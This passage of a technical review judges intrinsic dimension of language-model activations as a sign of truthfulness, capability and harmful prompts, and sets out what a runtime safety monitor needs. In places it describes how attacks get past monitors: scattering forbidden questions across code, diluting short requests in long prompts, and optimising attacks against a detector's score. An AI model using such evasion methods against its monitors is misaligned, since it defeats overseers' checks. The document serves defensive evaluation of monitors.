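Cutting the rambling endings off the answers raised semantic entropy's score on Llama from 0.53 to 0.75, but local dimension only reached 0.58. The endings therefore explain most of the weakness of semantic entropy in this test, but little of the weakness of local dimension. Local dimension might have done worse because the new models had been trained to follow instructions, whereas Llama 2 was a base model, or because the answers were labelled differently. The choice of layer also mattered. Yin and colleagues' rule picks the layer just after the one with the highest total dimension, which in the newer models was often far from the best one.

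Wang and colleagues also use intrinsic dimension to choose the layer for a trained classifier. They use TwoNN to estimate the dimension of the last-token activations at every layer, using the 10,000 labelled answers set aside for training and validation. They then choose the first layer where the estimate peaks, skipping a peak if the estimates afterwards climb steadily for seven layers to a higher value. The classifier scores in the table come from layers chosen this way. Choosing the layer with the lowest validation loss worked almost as well, scoring 0.725 for Llama and 0.846 for Mistral on whole answers. The dimension rule is faster, taking about 10 seconds for all 32 layers compared with 30 seconds, but the classifier still needs labelled examples.

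The same experiment provides good evidence that dimension carries little of the information about truth. When the answers were cut to one sentence, the Llama classifier became much better at separating true answers from false ones, improving from 0.725 to 0.875, while the estimated dimension at the chosen layers hardly changed.

### A shift that dimension cannot detect

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with prewritten correct and incorrect answers. They fed these answers to 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters and recorded the last token's activation.

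A very simple rule separated the two kinds of answer. Cho and colleagues averaged the activations of the correct answers to get a point μ₁, did the same for the incorrect ones to get μ₂, and scored a new activation x by

exp(−|x − μ₁|) / (exp(−|x − μ₁|) + exp(−|x − μ₂|)).

The score is above one half when x is closer to the average correct answer. The activations were first reduced to the eight directions that varied most with the labels. In nine models, this rule reached an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.94, about the same as trained classifiers. Without the reduction, it still reached 0.72 to 0.91, so the separation already exists in the original activations.

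Intrinsic dimension cannot detect a uniform shift between two groups of activations. Suppose the false answers' activations were the true answers' activations plus one fixed vector. The distances within each group would be identical, so the two dimensions would be too, yet comparing each activation's distance to the two group averages could separate the groups perfectly. Dimension could help only if the groups also differed in shape. On Qwen2 7B, a classifier that takes each group's shape into account scored 0.921, compared with 0.913 for one that uses only the two averages, and that gain is much smaller than the variation between test splits.

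If the mean shift is the main signal, it could also explain why local dimension sometimes works. When most reference answers are true, the false ones form a smaller, separate group. They have fewer close neighbours, which can raise their estimated dimension. In a balanced reference set, neither group would be more isolated. Changing the share of true answers in the reference set while keeping the scored answers the same would test this explanation.

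Cho and colleagues' reference set was balanced, and local dimension scored 0.51 to 0.58 on it, even though they chose after seeing the results whether a high or a low dimension should count as false. But their test is not a close replication. They used 20 neighbours instead of 500, and Yin and colleagues had found that more neighbours work better. People had also written both the correct and the incorrect answers, so if the original signal came from false answers mixing human and machine text, it would not appear here. The result is therefore better evidence against a general link between dimension and falsehood than against the original method. In the same study, the length of the activation vector was a better signal than local dimension on two of the three models compared, but it was still poor, scoring about 0.61 and 0.62.

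Local dimension requires no labelled answers, which would be an advantage if labels were scarce. However, the two averages need few labels. On Qwen2 7B, they reached 0.78 with 25 labelled examples and 0.91 with 400.

The averages also have serious weaknesses. Classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, because the direction that separates true from false differs between datasets. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models. A larger problem for monitoring is that people wrote the answers used in the main results. On multiple-choice questions, the score on Qwen2 7B fell from 0.957 for supplied answers to 0.688 for answers the model chose itself. The lower score is below the averages Yin and colleagues reported for local dimension on generated answers, although the questions and models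 differ.

### Dimension and accuracy across models

To test claims about capability, researchers run the same questions through several models, estimate the intrinsic dimension of each model's whole cloud of last-token activations, and compare it with the model's accuracy. If dimension and accuracy were closely linked, researchers could estimate how capable a model is without knowing the correct answers.

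Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) ran the broadest test in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, comparing 28 open models on multiple-choice questions. Their ten datasets covered topics such as grammar, sentiment, school subjects and causal reasoning, each with 872 to 7,600 prompts. They used the MLE with every k from 12 to 24, TwoNN without the largest tenth of the ratios, and GRIDE with the 20th and 40th neighbours. Most estimates lay between 5 and 37, although the activations have between 768 and several thousand coordinates.

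In the LLaMA family, models with a lower dimension at the last layer tended to be more accurate. But the strength of the correlation varied widely between datasets, and it disappeared when Joshi and colleagues looked at all the models that beat the baseline accuracy. They call last-layer dimension a "very weak" proxy for how well a model generalises.

Even the correlation within the LLaMA family is based on only six models, three of which are fine-tuned versions of the other three. With six independent models, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and because these models are closely related in pairs, the actual threshold is higher. Sampling error also affects the dimension estimates. On the smallest dataset, which has 872 prompts, it can make two TwoNN estimates near 20 differ by about 2, at least if their errors are independent.

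Comparisons between models on one dataset are more reliable than comparisons between datasets. Every model answers the same questions in the same format, whereas the datasets differ in size, prompt length and number of answer options. AG News, a collection of news articles, supplied nearly nine times as many prompts as the smallest dataset, and its prompts were more than twice as long.

### Accuracy or decisiveness

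A low dimension at the last layer could mean that a model is confident in its answer, whether or not the answer is right. If the model has to answer A, B, C or D and strongly favours one letter each time, its final activations may gather in four tight groups. Confident wrong answers would produce the same groups. Joshi and colleagues describe dimension mainly as a sign of decisiveness.

To find the layer at which a model's answer emerges, Joshi and colleagues converted each layer's activation into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. In many models, the accuracy of these predictions rose sharply just after the dimension peaked. The peak was clearest in the output of the layer's MLP, a small network that processes each token separately and adds its result to the activation. The dimension of the activation itself changed more gradually. Joshi and colleagues caution that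 this correlation does not show that compression causes the answer to emerge.

The pattern also depends on the task. Arithmetic questions such as "What is 12 plus 7?" require the model to produce the number itself. On these questions, the larger Pythia models' accuracy began to rise where the dimension reached a low point, rather than right after a peak. A rule that identifies the decisive layer in multiple-choice questions could therefore pick the wrong layer in arithmetic.

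Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the last-layer dimension and, in the larger Pythia models, usually raised accuracy. Joshi and colleagues interpret this as more efficient compression. But if every prompt starts with the same examples, the prompts become more alike, which could lower the dimension without any improvement in reasoning. A control could use examples with the same format and length but wrong answers. If the dimension fell just as far, the drop would not be a sign of better reasoning.

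Training can also move dimension and accuracy in the same direction. Yin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to follow instructions for 3,000 steps and tested it every 300 steps on samples of 1,000 questions, again with 500 neighbours. Accuracy and dimension both rose overall on TriviaQA and TydiQA, and both dipped on TriviaQA at steps 600 and 1,800. The same researchers had found that, within a single model, true answers have a lower dimension than false ones. If truthfulness were the main influence on dimension, the average should therefore have fallen as the model gave more true answers. The rise suggests that training changes the activations in other ways that affect dimension more.

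Prasad and colleagues' link between effective reasoning and low dimension does not help here, since it concerns trainable parameters.

### Similar dimensions in unequal models

Cho and colleagues found similar intrinsic dimensions in models with very different abilities, which suggests that dimension doesn't measure capability. In models from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 14 billion, the dimension was between 8 and 12 at the layer where correctness was easiest to decode. They estimated it with the MLE, averaged over k from 5 to 20. Probes for correctness at these layers had AUROCs ranging from 0.80 for the smallest model to 0.95 for the largest.

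Such similar values are evidence against using dimension to measure capability, but two other explanations need to be ruled out. First, the estimator may be too insensitive to detect a real difference. It would probably detect a large difference in this range, since the MLE clearly separated 10-dimensional from 20-dimensional spheres even with 500 points, but it could easily miss a difference between 10 and 11. Second, the questions may limit the measured dimension. All the models processed the same questions and answers, and a narrow set of texts may not reveal the extra distinctions that a larger model can make. Repeating the comparison on more varied texts would test this.

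Across the models and layers that Cho and colleagues examined, lower dimension was associated with better detection of correctness, but the correlation was −0.43, so dimension accounts for only 18 percent of the variation in detection. Both quantities also change with depth, so much of the correlation could reflect a layer's position in the network. In GPT-2, dimension fell from 14.2 halfway through the network to 11.5 at three quarters, but detection worsened from 0.70 to 0.67.

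A higher intrinsic dimension in a more capable model may also reflect the model's greater width rather than its capability. Cho and colleagues measured three GPT-2 models with widths of 768, 1,024 and 1,280 coordinates. At the start of the models, the estimates were 24.3, 32.1 and 41.2, each close to 3.2 percent of the width. At the last layer, they were 8.9, 8.3 and 11.8, which are not proportional to width.

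Expressing dimension as a percentage of the width creates the opposite problem. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports that the intrinsic dimension of activations is 1 to 3 percent of the width in six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. A dimension of 20 is 2.6 percent of the smallest GPT-2's 768 coordinates but 1.3 percent of the largest version's 1,600. Most of the reported range could therefore appear even if all six models had the same intrinsic dimension, and the wider models would look more compressed only because of their width.

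Mabrok mainly aims to describe the limits of a finite vocabulary. In this theory, the model's states form a smooth manifold of dimension k, and each token covers one region of it. Expressing a state as a token loses some of its meaning, and Mabrok proves that the average loss is at least a constant times (V/N)^(2/k), where V is the manifold's volume and N is the number of tokens. Doubling the vocabulary lowers this bound by about 7 percent when k = 20 and by about 3 percent when k = 40. A claim about what a larger vocabulary could achieve therefore depends on an accurate estimate of k, and the common estimators are least reliable when k is high.

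Mabrok tested another prediction of the theory in all six models. Near a boundary between two regions, the model gives two tokens almost the same probability. The theory predicts that the share of states within a small margin ε of a boundary grows in proportion to ε, and the measurements fit this well, with R² above 0.985. But almost any smooth distribution of margins would give the same result, because if the density of states is roughly constant close to a boundary, doubling the margin doubles the share, whether the manifold has 20 dimensions or 700. The good fit therefore does not confirm that the dimension is low, and it is little evidence of what the models can do.

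### Why vocabulary vectors can seem to fill the whole space

Estimates for the initial token vectors disagree even more. At small radii, Robinson and colleagues found a median dimension equal to the ambient dimension for Llemma's vocabulary and a median of 389 for GPT-2's. Cho and colleagues' nearest-neighbour estimate at the start of GPT-2 was 24.3.

These numbers describe different sets of points at different distances. Robinson and colleagues used the whole vocabulary. The model learns a separate vector for every token, so these tens of thousands of vectors need not lie on a smooth surface with few dimensions. If most other tokens are almost the same distance from a given token, a slight increase in the radius takes in a great many of them at once, which makes the growth rate very high. Cho and colleagues used the final tokens of answers to questions. Many answers end in the same few tokens,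 so these tokens cover only a small part of the vocabulary.

Small samples also keep nearest-neighbour estimates far below the ambient dimension. For 1,000 points of random noise spread evenly in every direction across 768 dimensions, an MLE with 12 neighbours would give only about 125. An estimate in the tens does mean that the activations are much more structured than such noise. But an estimate far below 768 is no evidence that a model is efficient or capable, because a sample this small would almost never give a value near 768.

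### What would support a capability claim

A convincing study would compare models that differ as little as possible except in capability. The Pythia models suit this because they come in many sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. Training several copies of each size from different random starting points would show how much intrinsic dimension varies by chance. A difference between two sizes would count only if it exceeded the variation between copies of the same size.

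Each model should process the same prompts, with the same final token, and the estimator should use the same number of neighbours for every model. The prompts should be varied enough that the dataset does not limit the dimension. Researchers would have to fix the layer and the estimator on one group of models and then predict the accuracy of others, because with 32 layers and several estimators to choose from, someone who looks at the results first can nearly always find a correlation. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80 percent probability takes about 29 independent models, and chat versions of the same base model are not independent.

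Intrinsic dimension would also have to predict accuracy better than simpler measures, such as parameter count or average surprisal on ordinary text. Larger models are usually more accurate, so anything that changes with size will correlate with accuracy to some degree.

The most informative experiment would separate accuracy from decisiveness by training two copies of a model on the same questions, one with correct answers and the other with wrong answers that are just as consistent and as easy to learn. If the last-layer dimension fell equally in both copies, the dimension would measure how firmly a model commits to an answer. If it fell only in the copy trained on correct answers, and the result held for other models and tasks, that would support the capability claim.

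## What a runtime monitor would need from an estimator

Measuring dimension and detecting harm each have requirements that the other does not. An estimator that always returned half the true dimension would detect attacks as well as a perfect one, because halving every score doesn't change how the prompts rank. Even a perfect estimator would be useless to a monitor if harmful and harmless prompts had the same dimension.

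| Requirement | To measure the true dimension | To detect harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Low variance on short prompts | Helpful, but averaging over many prompts can replace it | Needed for every single prompt |
| No drift with prompt length | Needed | Needed |
| No drift with vocabulary | Wrong if vocabulary really changes the dimension | Needed |
| Agreement across neighbourhood scales | Needed | Optional if the scale stays fixed |
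| A threshold that survives model updates and new topics | Irrelevant | Needed |
| Values while the model is still writing | Irrelevant | Needed for monitoring responses |
| Low cost | Matters little in a one-off study | Needed, because the monitor checks all traffic |

The two aims conflict over vocabulary. If a varied vocabulary spreads a prompt's activations in more directions, an accurate estimator will give a higher value, and a monitor using it will flag some harmless prompts for their wording.

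### Why the false positive rate has to be so low

Suppose a monitor flags 94 percent of harmful prompts and 6 percent of harmless ones. These rates would produce the 0.94 accuracy that Viswanathan and colleagues report for their dimension classifier on MALICIOUS, though other combinations would too. In a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 94 percent of the flagged prompts would be harmful.

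In deployment, perhaps one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Out of a million prompts, the monitor would then flag 940 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 59,940 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 1.5 percent of those 60,880 flags would be correct. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, that share drops to 0.16 percent. For half of the flags to be correct at one harmful prompt in 1,000, the false positive rate would have to fall from 6 percent to 0.094 percent.

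A rate of 6 percent is too high for blocking prompts automatically. The defence in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, which skips the layers most affected by an attack, has a similar problem. It stopped 78 percent of jailbreaks on a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training and preserved the model's normal behaviour on 94 percent of harmless prompts. At that rate, it would disrupt about 60,000 answers per million harmless prompts.

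The same rate can be acceptable when a flag only triggers a closer check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic. Its first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The combined system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic, so at most about 0.05 percent of harmless exchanges raised a false alarm.

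Suppose the second stage in the example catches 95 percent of the harmful prompts it receives and flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It raises 893 correct flags and 599 false ones, so 60 percent are correct. The 1 percent may be optimistic, because the harmless prompts that reach the second stage already look suspicious. The second stage also can't recover the 60 harmful prompts that the first stage missed. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* explains that a first stage can tolerate many false positives as long as most of them go on to the second check.

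### Variance on short prompts

The more widely scores vary among prompts of the same kind, the further apart the averages for harmful and harmless prompts must be. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, and those of harmful prompts follow the same distribution shifted upwards. A threshold with a false positive rate of 6 percent lies 1.55 standard deviations above the harmless average. To catch 94 percent of attacks, the harmful average must lie another 1.55 above the threshold, for a total shift of 3.1. Catching the same share of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent requires a shift of 4.6 standard deviations.

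For token clouds with a dimension near 10, TwoNN's sampling error alone gives the following requirements.

| Prompt length | Standard error | Shift needed at 6% FPR | Shift needed at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 2.2 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| 100 tokens | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Real differences between harmless prompts also make the estimates vary. Genre alone can shift the estimate by up to three, which increases the shift a monitor would need to see before flagging a prompt, even a long one.

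GRIDE is somewhat more precise than TwoNN. If the ratios at different points are independent, its standard error with the second and fourth neighbours is about 0.72·d/√N, compared with d/√N for TwoNN, so it needs about half as many tokens for the same precision. Combining layers also helps, but 32 layers do not provide 32 independent measurements. Viswanathan and colleagues found correlations above 0.6 between the dimension at internal layers and at the last layer.

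A score that compares the prompt's last token with a bank of reference texts avoids the problem, because its precision depends on the number of neighbours in the bank, not the prompt's length. With 1,000 neighbours, the MLE has a standard error of about 3 percent, even for a five-word question. This is the only approach in the literature that meets the requirement for one-sentence requests, though the score can still depend on the final token and on how isolated the prompt is.

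### Long prompts and hidden attacks

If the estimate rises with length, a single threshold will flag long harmless documents and miss short attacks. A monitor could prevent this by taking the same number of tokens, say 500, from every prompt longer than that. The bias-corrected participation ratio of Chun and colleagues may make a fixed sample size unnecessary, but it still needs to be tested on token clouds. Neither remedy removes the effect of vocabulary. To account for it, a monitor could use harmless prompts to fit a model that predicts the dimension from length, the number of different words and average surprisal, and then score each new prompt by how far its estimated dimension is from the prediction.

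Averaging over a long prompt can also dilute the signal from a short harmful request, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show for ordinary probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They tested detectors for cyberattack requests on prompts that surround a short request with a lot of computer code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99 percent of these attacks. Probes that score a prompt by its highest-scoring tokens avoid this dilution but can raise many false alarms, because a long text contains many tokens that could score high. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82 percent of long harmless prompts.

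The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3 percent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of the long harmless prompts, although they had trained it only on short prompts.

TwoNN and GRIDE have the same weakness as the averaging probe when they summarise a whole prompt, but they need larger windows. With ten tokens, TwoNN's standard error is 32 percent of the estimate. Windows of 500 tokens would be precise enough, but a million-token prompt contains 2,000 of them. If each window had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, the monitor would flag 86 percent of harmless prompts of that length. To flag only 0.1 percent of them, it would need a false alarm rate of about one in two million per window.

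### A fixed neighbourhood scale

The choice of k should not change which prompts look suspicious to a monitor. The estimate itself can vary with k, since the operator can choose one value and keep it. Viswanathan and colleagues chose the second and fourth neighbours after comparing eight scales on a single prompt. A more relevant check for a detector would be to score thousands of prompts at several scales and compare their rankings. If the rankings differ, the detector's accuracy may depend on a lucky choice of k.

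A fixed k also covers a larger share of a shorter prompt. Twenty neighbours are 2 percent of a 1,000-token prompt but 20 percent of a 100-token prompt. GRIDE makes it easy to compare scales, while the participation ratio does not require choosing one.

### Model updates and new topics

Developers update their models often, and an update can change what a score means. In *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues converted each token's activation at an intermediate layer into a provisional next-token prediction, computed the prediction's entropy, and measured how often entropy fell from one token to the next. Entropy fell more often for harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen models, but rose more often for them in Gemma. A rule tuned on Llama would therefore work backwards on Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues warn that the direction may also need to be determined again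 after a model is trained further.

Estimators based on distance ratios have the advantage that doubling the length of every activation doesn't change their estimates. Training can still change them, though. When Yin and colleagues trained Llama 2 to follow instructions, the dimension of its answers rose overall.

After a model update, an operator can rescore a fixed set of harmless prompts and move the threshold to restore the old false positive rate. This requires no attack examples, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor still catches attacks. If the detector uses a reference bank, the operator also has to recompute it, since activations from the old and new models are not comparable. A classifier on the 32-layer profile may need retraining on labelled attacks.

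Setting the threshold takes more harmless prompts than many studies use. Zhang and colleagues tested several earlier detectors with thresholds set at a 5 percent false positive rate on 200 harmless prompts. Only about ten of those prompts lie above the threshold, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2.5 to 8.5 percent. An operator would need about 10,000 prompts to set a 0.1 percent rate with the same relative precision, and as many again for each topic or length range with its own threshold.

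### Scores while the model is writing

Some attacks are visible only in the response. Cunningham and colleagues describe prompts that scatter the words of a forbidden question across functions in a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it. Other prompts tell the model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless ones. Anthropic's earlier system checked prompts and responses separately. Judging each response together with its prompt reduced the rate at which hired attackers found serious weaknesses from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts.

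A linear probe suits this task because it gives a score at every token. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average in deployment, so that one odd token does not trigger an alarm.

Earlier activations do not change when the model writes a new token, so a monitor can in principle update a token cloud by computing only the distances from the new activation to the old ones. But the estimate changes slowly. After a 1,000-token prompt, the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer make up less than 5 percent of the cloud. Using only the response's tokens would avoid this dilution, but the estimate would not be reliable until the model had written several hundred words.

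Comparing each new token's activations with a reference bank gives a score immediately, but the bank would have to contain activations from the middle of responses as well as the ends of texts. Otherwise almost every token might look unusual.

### What the computation costs

In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 coordinates, a forward pass (one run over the prompt) takes about 8 billion multiplications per token, one for each parameter. Attention adds more computation because it compares each token with all earlier ones.

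The squared distance between activations x and y is |x|² + |y|² − 2x·y, so most of the computation is the inner product x·y, which takes 4,096 multiplications. For n tokens and 32 layers, computing all the pairwise distances takes n² × 4,096 × 32 multiplications. Attention takes about the same number, because it computes one inner product and one weighted sum for each pair of tokens. The table gives the totals in trillions of multiplications.

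| Prompt length | Parameters | Attention | All pairwise distances | Distances as a share of the forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 8 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.6% |
| 10,000 tokens | 80 | 13 | 13 | 14% |
| 100,000 tokens | 800 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 62% |

Distance is symmetric, so calculating it once per pair halves the compute, to 0.8 percent at 1,000 tokens and 31 percent at 100,000. Using one layer instead of 32 divides the compute by 32. Sampling a fixed number of tokens from every prompt keeps it from growing with prompt length.

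The participation ratio does not require the distances. For long prompts, a monitor can compute it from the covariance matrix of the coordinates, which takes 4,096² multiplications per token and layer. The total grows linearly with prompt length and is about 2.5 percent of the forward pass's compute at 100,000 tokens.

Memory can be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. To keep updating distances as the model generates text, the monitor has to store every activation. At two bytes per coordinate, that takes 262 megabytes for 1,000 tokens and 26 gigabytes for 100,000.

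One comparison with a reference bank of 15,000 texts at all 32 layers takes about 2 billion multiplications. This is negligible once per prompt, but repeating it for every generated token would add about 25 percent to the computation needed for generation.

### How other activation monitors compare

A linear probe on all 32 layers needs one multiplication per coordinate, or 131,072 per token. That is about 0.0016 percent of the forward pass at 1,000 tokens, and a smaller share for longer prompts, because the computation for attention grows faster than the computation for the probe. The full distance table takes n times as much computation as the probe, or 1,000 times as much at 1,000 tokens. Anthropic reported that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier with 2 percent of the protected model's parameters, which would be 160 million parameters for the example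 model.

Other small classifiers also take little compute. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues combine classifiers on the last token's activations from a few layers. Their detector has fewer than 5 million parameters and takes about 50 milliseconds, and its overhead does not grow with prompt length. They tested it on seven models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and report more than 94 percent accuracy under adversarial attacks.

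Entropy takes more compute than either. Calculating it at one layer adds about 6.4 percent to the forward pass at 1,000 tokens. Up to about 4,000 tokens, calculating all the distances at 32 layers takes less compute than calculating entropy at one layer.

The entropy signal of Nikolenko and colleagues also shows the risk of testing only on harmless prompts that are easy to tell from harmful ones. Against two collections of ordinary harmless prompts, its AUROC averaged 0.94 on Llama and Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma. Against harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, it fell to about 0.35 on Llama and Qwen and 0.44 on Gemma. A value below 0.5 means the signal tended to rate the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones. The "jailbreaks" in this study were mostly direct harmful requests, so the results provide little evidence about elaborate attacks.

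Kramár and colleagues report separate error rates for different kinds of prompts. Their results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The table compares their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a classifier.

| Test prompts | Type of error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | False positive | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False positive | 6.7% | 14.1% |
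| Harmless security conversations | False positive | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks | Missed attack | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Missed attack | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed attack | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Missed attack | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, but only about 12 percent of its flags would be correct if there were one short attack per 1,000 ordinary coding prompts. Consulting Gemini on the 8 percent of prompts where the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the uncertainty margins were wide.

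OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes form the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent and people. Demand for such monitors is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading their text.

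Intrinsic dimension has to compete with these probes even though it discards much of the information they use. For example, if a dangerous topic shifts all of a prompt's activations by the same vector, a probe can detect the shift, but the dimension of the token cloud stays the same.

Estimating dimension requires no labels, but other methods share this advantage. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected individual neurons as detectors without training them on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Unlike a dimension estimate, a neuron can respond to a specific subject.

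Intrinsic dimension could still be useful if it makes different mistakes from a monitor's other detectors. Cunningham and colleagues found that a linear probe and an external classifier agreed less than two external classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. A weak detector can improve a strong one if their mistakes differ, but nobody has shown that dimension does this.

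### An evaluation protocol

A test of a dimension-based monitor could follow these steps:

1. Fix the estimator, layers and neighbourhood scale before looking at the test results. Include prompts of every length that the monitor will encounter, especially those under 100 tokens.
2. Collect ordinary harmless traffic and, separately, harmless prompts that match the attacks in length, vocabulary, genre, final token and surprisal. Report a false positive rate for each, because an average would hide failures on the matched prompts.
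3. Set the threshold on ordinary traffic that is not part of the test. Cunningham and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 percent on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, to compare their classifiers. A dimension-based monitor should face the same standard, plus a looser one of about 5 percent if it is only meant as a first stage.
4. Leave whole families of attacks out of training. A classifier that has trained on role-play jailbreaks should face ciphers, gibberish suffixes and attacks spread over a conversation. Kramár and colleagues made sure that every test set differed in kind from the training data.
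5. Train the same classifier to separate two harmless topics. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, a 2026 paper on politically sensitive prompts, uses such controls, with pairs like food and technology. Its main probe had only 48 prompts with 4,096 coordinates each, so it could separate almost any two groups. If dimension separates harmless topics as well as it separates attacks, its accuracy on attacks is no evidence of a response to harm.
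6. Let an attacker optimise against the monitor. Zhang and colleagues did this by adding the detector's score to the quantity that an attack program minimises, and then counted attacks that both succeeded and escaped detection. Against HiddenDetect, an earlier detector based on activations, these made up 78 percent of attempts on Llama 2 and 90 percent on Vicuna. An attacker could lower a dimension score in the same way, or by hand, with a more repetitive vocabulary.

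Every rate should have a confidence interval. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless prompts, the true rate is probably below 0.1 percent, but measuring a rate of 0.1 percent to within a fifth of its value takes about 100,000 prompts. Precise-looking figures from small test sets can be very uncertain. The false positive rates that Kramár and colleagues give for harmless security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests the set contained 61 conversations. The 11.5 percent for their selected probe would then be seven false alarms, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 22 percent.

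Attacks from a single template are not independent either, so a confidence interval for the true positive rate should come from resampling whole attack families. Testing 1,000 variants of one jailbreak gives a precise estimate for that jailbreak but hardly any information about others.

The most important comparison is between a classifier that receives the prompt's length, its number of different words, its average surprisal and a linear probe's score, and one that receives all of these plus the 32 dimension estimates. The probe must be trained on other prompts, because its scores on its own training data would be unrealistically good and would hide any contribution from dimension. Any weights for combining the signals must also come from separate data. Cunningham and colleagues chose theirs on the test set, which can exaggerate the benefit of combining detectors, although equal weights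 worked nearly as well for their best pair.

Both classifiers should then score the same unfamiliar attacks at the same false positive rate. Suppose that, out of 1,000 independent attacks, the classifier with dimension catches 30 that the other misses, and misses 10 that the other catches. Adding dimension then raises the detection rate by 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.8 to 3.2. If the interval included zero, the test would not justify computing the dimension estimates, even if dimension alone classified 94 percent of prompts correctly.
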